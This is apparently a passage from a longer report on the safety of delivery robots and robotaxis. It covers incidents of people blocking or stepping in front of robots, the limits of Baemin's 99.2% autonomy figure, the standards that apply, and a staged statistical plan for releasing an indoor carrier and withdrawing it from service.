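On 14 October 2026, police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, for standing in front of a delivery robot. She regularly blocked robots for a few minutes at a time (Sottile, 2026, *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, CNN). Police said she ignored several orders to move and that officers cited her for disorderly conduct (*Retired Professor, 78, Arrested After Blocking Uber Eats Robot*, Tech Times UK, 2026). Marvin objects to robots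 taking couriers' jobs. She plans to dispute the charge and keep blocking robots (Wilkins, 2026, *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*).

The robot, an Avride machine carrying Uber Eats orders, seems to have just waited. The reporters don't mention any contact or say whether its navigation is learned. Marvin says she takes care to leave room for pedestrians, so the robot may have had room to go around her, but nobody reports whether it tried. She uses the same means as the bored visitor in the threat model but is far more patient, and improving the policy would not remove her reason for doing it.

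Carscoops' *PSA* describes a video from September 2026 in which a man hides behind a pole and jumps into the street in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The car stopped, and it stopped again each time he ran alongside it and repeated the attempt. Three stops without contact are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. The greater danger may have been to others, since a Jeep got stuck behind the Cybercab and had to change lanes. Tesla has described its city driving software since 2024 as a single end-to-end neural network, but the article doesn't establish which version this car ran or whether a remote operator was involved.

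Other people enter a robotaxi's path without meaning to. In January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica and was hit by a Waymo robotaxi, suffering minor injuries. Waymo, whose software relies heavily on learned models, said the car had braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car traveling about 1 mph slower, at just under 16 mph, would have stopped in time if it had begun braking at the same spot.

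*When Stopping Fails* lists a worse case, the Cruise robotaxi accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked, hit her, misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 m. Cruise used learned components to recognise and predict other road users, but the dragging came from what the software did after the impact. The carrier's fallback of driving slowly to the wall would be just as dangerous with someone underneath, so any contact should disable that fallback.

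### What a figure of 99.2% leaves out

In December 2026, the Korean company Woowa Brothers announced that its Baemin delivery robots in Seoul cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. There seems to be no published study behind the company's figure. *The Korea Times* reported it under the headline *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026), but the share of journeys completed without help could be very different from the share of distance.

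If the robots drive 99.2% of their distance without an operator, the share of trips that need help could still be low or high. The robots drive just over 7,000 km a month, so the other 0.8% is about 56 km. Suppose a round trip is 2 km long, which would make 3,500 trips a month, and an operator never takes over twice on one trip. If each takeover lasts 100 m, 16% of trips need help. If each lasts only 20 m, 80% of trips need help.

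A robot covers no distance while someone stands in front of it, so Marvin could have blocked every robot in the fleet every day without lowering the percentage. The company could also count a crossing as unaided when an operator confirms that it is safe to cross and the robot then drives itself. Lee doesn't report how the company defines an intervention, or how many collisions there were.

Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level, but total monthly interventions have risen about 13-fold. Monthly distance has grown 125-fold while distance per order has grown by only 17%, so there are roughly a hundred times as many deliveries.

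The number of robots each operator supervises has also risen, from two or three at launch to more than ten by April 2026 and more than 20 now, according to *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026), a Korean report on the same announcement. Operators no longer watch every robot continuously. The monitoring system gives them a task when a robot needs help, so a robot gets help only if the system detects the problem. A carrier that is confidently following a stranger would not signal a problem. Many robots can also need help at once. A power cut, for example, made several automated cars stop where they were. If 20 robots stop together and each needs two minutes of an operator's time, the last one waits 38 minutes for help.

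A remote operator cannot help when a person suddenly enters the robot's path. At a stopping gap of 2.1 m, the carrier has 0.83 s before contact. A remote-driving delay of 0.5 s, like the one measured earlier on a vehicle, would leave the operator a third of a second to notice the person and brake, with no time left for the brakes to work.

Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, repeats the Seoul figures under a headline claiming that remote staff steer the robot through every crosswalk. Lee's account doesn't support that claim. Rojas also reports a claim by Serve Robotics, an American operator, that replacing hand-written rules with one learned policy cut interventions by a third. The same policy raised speeds in difficult, crowded places by more than 50%. A robot moving 1.5 times as fast has 2.25 times the kinetic energy, so fewer interventions don't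 necessarily mean less harm.

The Seoul figure is not a result for an end-to-end policy either. 류 (2026), in *배민 배달로봇 '딜리', AI로 골목길 배우고 가상도로서 실력 검증*, reports from a company conference that Baemin's robots have used separate software for perception, planning and control, and that the company is now moving to end-to-end learning. The new policy will therefore need its own record. The old record is also uneven, because about 82% of the video the robots collected came from the busiest tenth of the roads. After the engineers gave priority to alleys and unusual events, the share of roads with any driving data rose from 13.7% to 28.2%.

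### What rules and standards ask for

**Foreseeable misuse.** The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, covers machines like the carrier but not cars approved for the road. Manufacturers must assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the instructions don't intend but that readily predictable human behaviour may cause. Children raising their hands to stop the carrier is clearly foreseeable misuse, and after the events in Philadelphia, deliberate blocking would be hard to call unforeseeable. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. A visitor who halts the carrier in front of a fire exit creates a hazard, though halting it in an open lobby may not.

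The current edition of ISO 3691-4, from 2023, covers driverless trucks in factories and warehouses. The truck must detect people in its path and stop before hitting them. Testers check this with stationary test pieces. The standard leaves the additional hazards of public areas to other standards, so a warehouse certificate does not settle whether the truck may cross a lobby. The American counterpart, ANSI/ITSDF B56.5, explicitly covers people who step into the path inside the stopping distance. The vehicle must then brake, but it is not required to avoid contact.

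Tests for cars are more demanding. Euro NCAP, a European rating programme separate from the legal requirements, sends a child dummy out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h. The American standard FMVSS 127, as adopted in 2024, will require new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians by day and night from September 2029. UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping, requires a car to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. None of these applies to the carrier, though a tester can borrow their methods. The dummies follow a fixed track, so they don't represent someone who comes back to try again to confuse the robot.

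Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard for self-driving vehicles, based on the safety of careful and competent human drivers, but leaves much of the detail to later regulations. In the United States, the road safety agency is investigating Tesla's Cybercab. According to Carscoops, it is examining how far Tesla's certification of the car relied on treating some safety standards as inapplicable. The outcome may therefore reveal little about how the car responds to people who jump out in front of it.

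South Korea certifies outdoor robots under its Intelligent Robots Act and allows those heavier than 100 kg to drive at up to 10 km/h and lighter ones at up to 15 km/h (전, 2026, *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상*). Baemin's new model weighs 8% less than the old one, putting it below 100 kg (Ko, 2026, *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot*). At 15 km/h, it has about twice the kinetic energy of the old model at 10 km/h. It is therefore still necessary to calculate a certified robot's stopping distances and test it at the speed it will use.

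ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots. Its 2014 edition requires manufacturers to limit the harm from a robot's wrong decisions, whether they come from a trained network or hand-written rules. A revision extends the standard to service robots more generally, so a buyer should check which edition a certificate refers to. For automated vehicles, *When Stopping Fails* describes a draft standard, IEEE P3474, that proposes scenarios and measures for judging whether road users can understand and predict a vehicle's behaviour.

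The Machinery Regulation requires independent assessment when a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function. The carrier's learned steering policy may fall outside this requirement if a separate, hand-written stop protects people from the carrier. A learned filter, like the camera-based one of Yoo and colleagues, does perform a safety function, but it is debatable whether a network whose parameters stay fixed after training counts as self-evolving. A manufacturer should settle this with an assessor before relying on such a filter.

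### A release decision for the carrier

Suppose the owner of an office building wants the carrier to deliver parcels across a public lobby and along the corridors. Counts made with a hand-pushed trolley suggest that about ten people a day will step out in front of the carrier, or 200 in a month of 20 working days. The owner will accept contact in at most 0.5% of these cases, which is one contact a month, and no contact at more than 0.5 m/s.

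In the tests, a foam dummy stepped out 60 times and the carrier never touched it. That result is still consistent with a contact rate as high as 4.9%, or about ten contacts in 200 encounters. The true rate may be much lower, but the owner has no evidence that it is. Showing a rate below 0.5% would take 598 runs without contact. The dummy always stepped out at least 70 cm ahead, far enough away for the carrier to stop from full speed, but real visitors will sometimes step out closer.

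On this evidence, the owner should not let the carrier drive at full speed without supervision. Four measures could change the case.

At half speed, the carrier can stop in time if someone steps out 50 cm ahead of it. At full speed, it hits them at 0.63 m/s, which breaks the owner's second condition. Slowing down only near doorways adds little time. A 100 m route with five doorways and a 3 m slow zone before each takes about 115 s instead of 100 s. The tester has to repeat the runs with the speed limit in place, because a policy may behave oddly when something else slows the robot down, as happened with the NAVER robot before its developers added the software bumper to the simulator.

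Suppose a safety layer, a distance-based stop with its own sensor, also passes 60 runs with the policy switched off. If both systems' failure rates are at their upper limit of 4.9% and the failures are independent, both fail together in 0.24% of encounters, or about once in 400. If a fifth of each system's failures have a common cause, such as a glass door that neither sensor detects, the joint failure rate is 1.1%, or about two contacts a month. Both systems also use the same brakes, so the layer does not protect a person who steps out inside the stopping distance.

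The layer has to cover every direction in which the robot can move. Baemin's head of robotics told 전 (2026), in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*, that the company's earlier robot had a partial blind spot directly behind it, which a camera now covers. A layer can also cause collisions. Rojas reports that a Serve robot in Los Angeles repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter, and that the company blamed the system that was supposed to predict people's intentions and give way.

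An attendant with a wireless stop button might need 1 s to notice a person and press it. The carrier would travel 1 m in that time and another 33 cm while braking, so the attendant could not stop it in time for anyone who steps out less than about 1.3 m ahead. Staff are much more useful for slower problems. They can stop the carrier from following a stranger, push it away from an exit or ask a visitor to stop blocking it. They can also help someone it has hit.

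The owner can release the carrier in stages and withdraw it after the first contact, so that a bad policy causes one contact instead of ten a month. The supervision changes between stages, but the speed limits and software should stay the same so that encounters from every stage can be counted together.

| Stage | Supervision | Total encounters without contact before moving on | Chance of getting that far if the contact rate is 4.9% | Same, if it is 1% |
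|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attendant beside the carrier | 20 (2 days) | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | Attendant in the same part of the building | 100 (10 days) | 0.7% | 37% |
| 3 | Staff on call | 598 (60 days) | Almost none | 0.2% |

The first stage is meant to reveal gross mistakes while someone is close enough to help. It is too short to prove much, since a carrier with a contact rate of 4.9% still has a 37% chance of passing. The second stage would catch nearly every carrier with that rate, but more than a third of those with a rate of 1% would pass. Visitors may also behave better when an attendant is present, so the first two stages may make the carrier look safer than it is. A cautious owner would therefore start counting the 598 encounters at the third stage.

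The owner can therefore approve the first stage, with half speed near doorways and the independent stop, once the carrier has passed new runs in that configuration. The owner has to wait for the later results before approving unsupervised work.

### What should take the robot out of service

The owner should write down the reasons for withdrawal before the launch, when nobody yet has a delivery schedule to defend. For the carrier, they could be:

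| Event in the log | Response |
|---|---|
| The moving carrier touches a person | Stop on the spot, help the person, withdraw the carrier |
| Someone walks into the stationary carrier | Review the video the same day |
| The carrier follows the wrong person for more than 1 m | Switch off following until the developers find the cause |
| It blocks an exit for more than 10 s | Withdraw it from that route |
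| Four or more near misses in 20 encounters | Return to stage 1 and review |
| The safety layer intervenes twice as often as in the tests | Return to stage 1 and review |
| Recording fails | Finish the trip under supervision, then stop service |
| The policy or safety software changes | Repeat the tests and restart the count |

The near-miss rule assumes that the carrier had three near misses in its 60 test runs, a rate of 5%. At that rate, a block of 20 encounters would include four or more near misses by chance 1.6% of the time. The owner would check 30 blocks over 60 working days, so the chance of at least one false alarm would be 38%. That is acceptable for a rule that brings back the attendant, but would be too high for one that ended the service.

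To apply these rules, the owner needs a recording of each encounter from about 30 s before it to 30 s after. It should contain the sensor readings, the policy's command, the command the motors received, the software version and anything a remote operator did. The log should also count each request for help and record how long the carrier stood waiting, because neither can be worked out from a percentage of distance. For software that performs safety functions, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to enable the recording of safety-related decisions. It also requires that this data be kept for one year and a log of safety software versions for five. Recordings of visitors also fall under privacy law, so the owner should delete those that contain no incident as soon as the rules allow.

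An investigator must receive the whole recording. After the San Francisco accident, regulators did not at first get a full account of the dragging, which was the worst failure. A clip that ended at the first impact would have left it out.

After a withdrawal, the developers can reproduce the event in simulation to check whether a correction works. 류 reports that Woowa Brothers does this with events from the street, and also runs simulated tests at 4 a.m. every day so that its engineers can trace a new fault to a single day's changes. The company then tests outdoors for three days, down from five. Three eight-hour days would allow 240 six-minute runs, enough to put an upper limit of 1.2% on the rate of one kind of failure if none occurred. Once the carrier passes the replay in simulation, it should be tested again with the foam dummy and then return to stage 1 with the count at zero.
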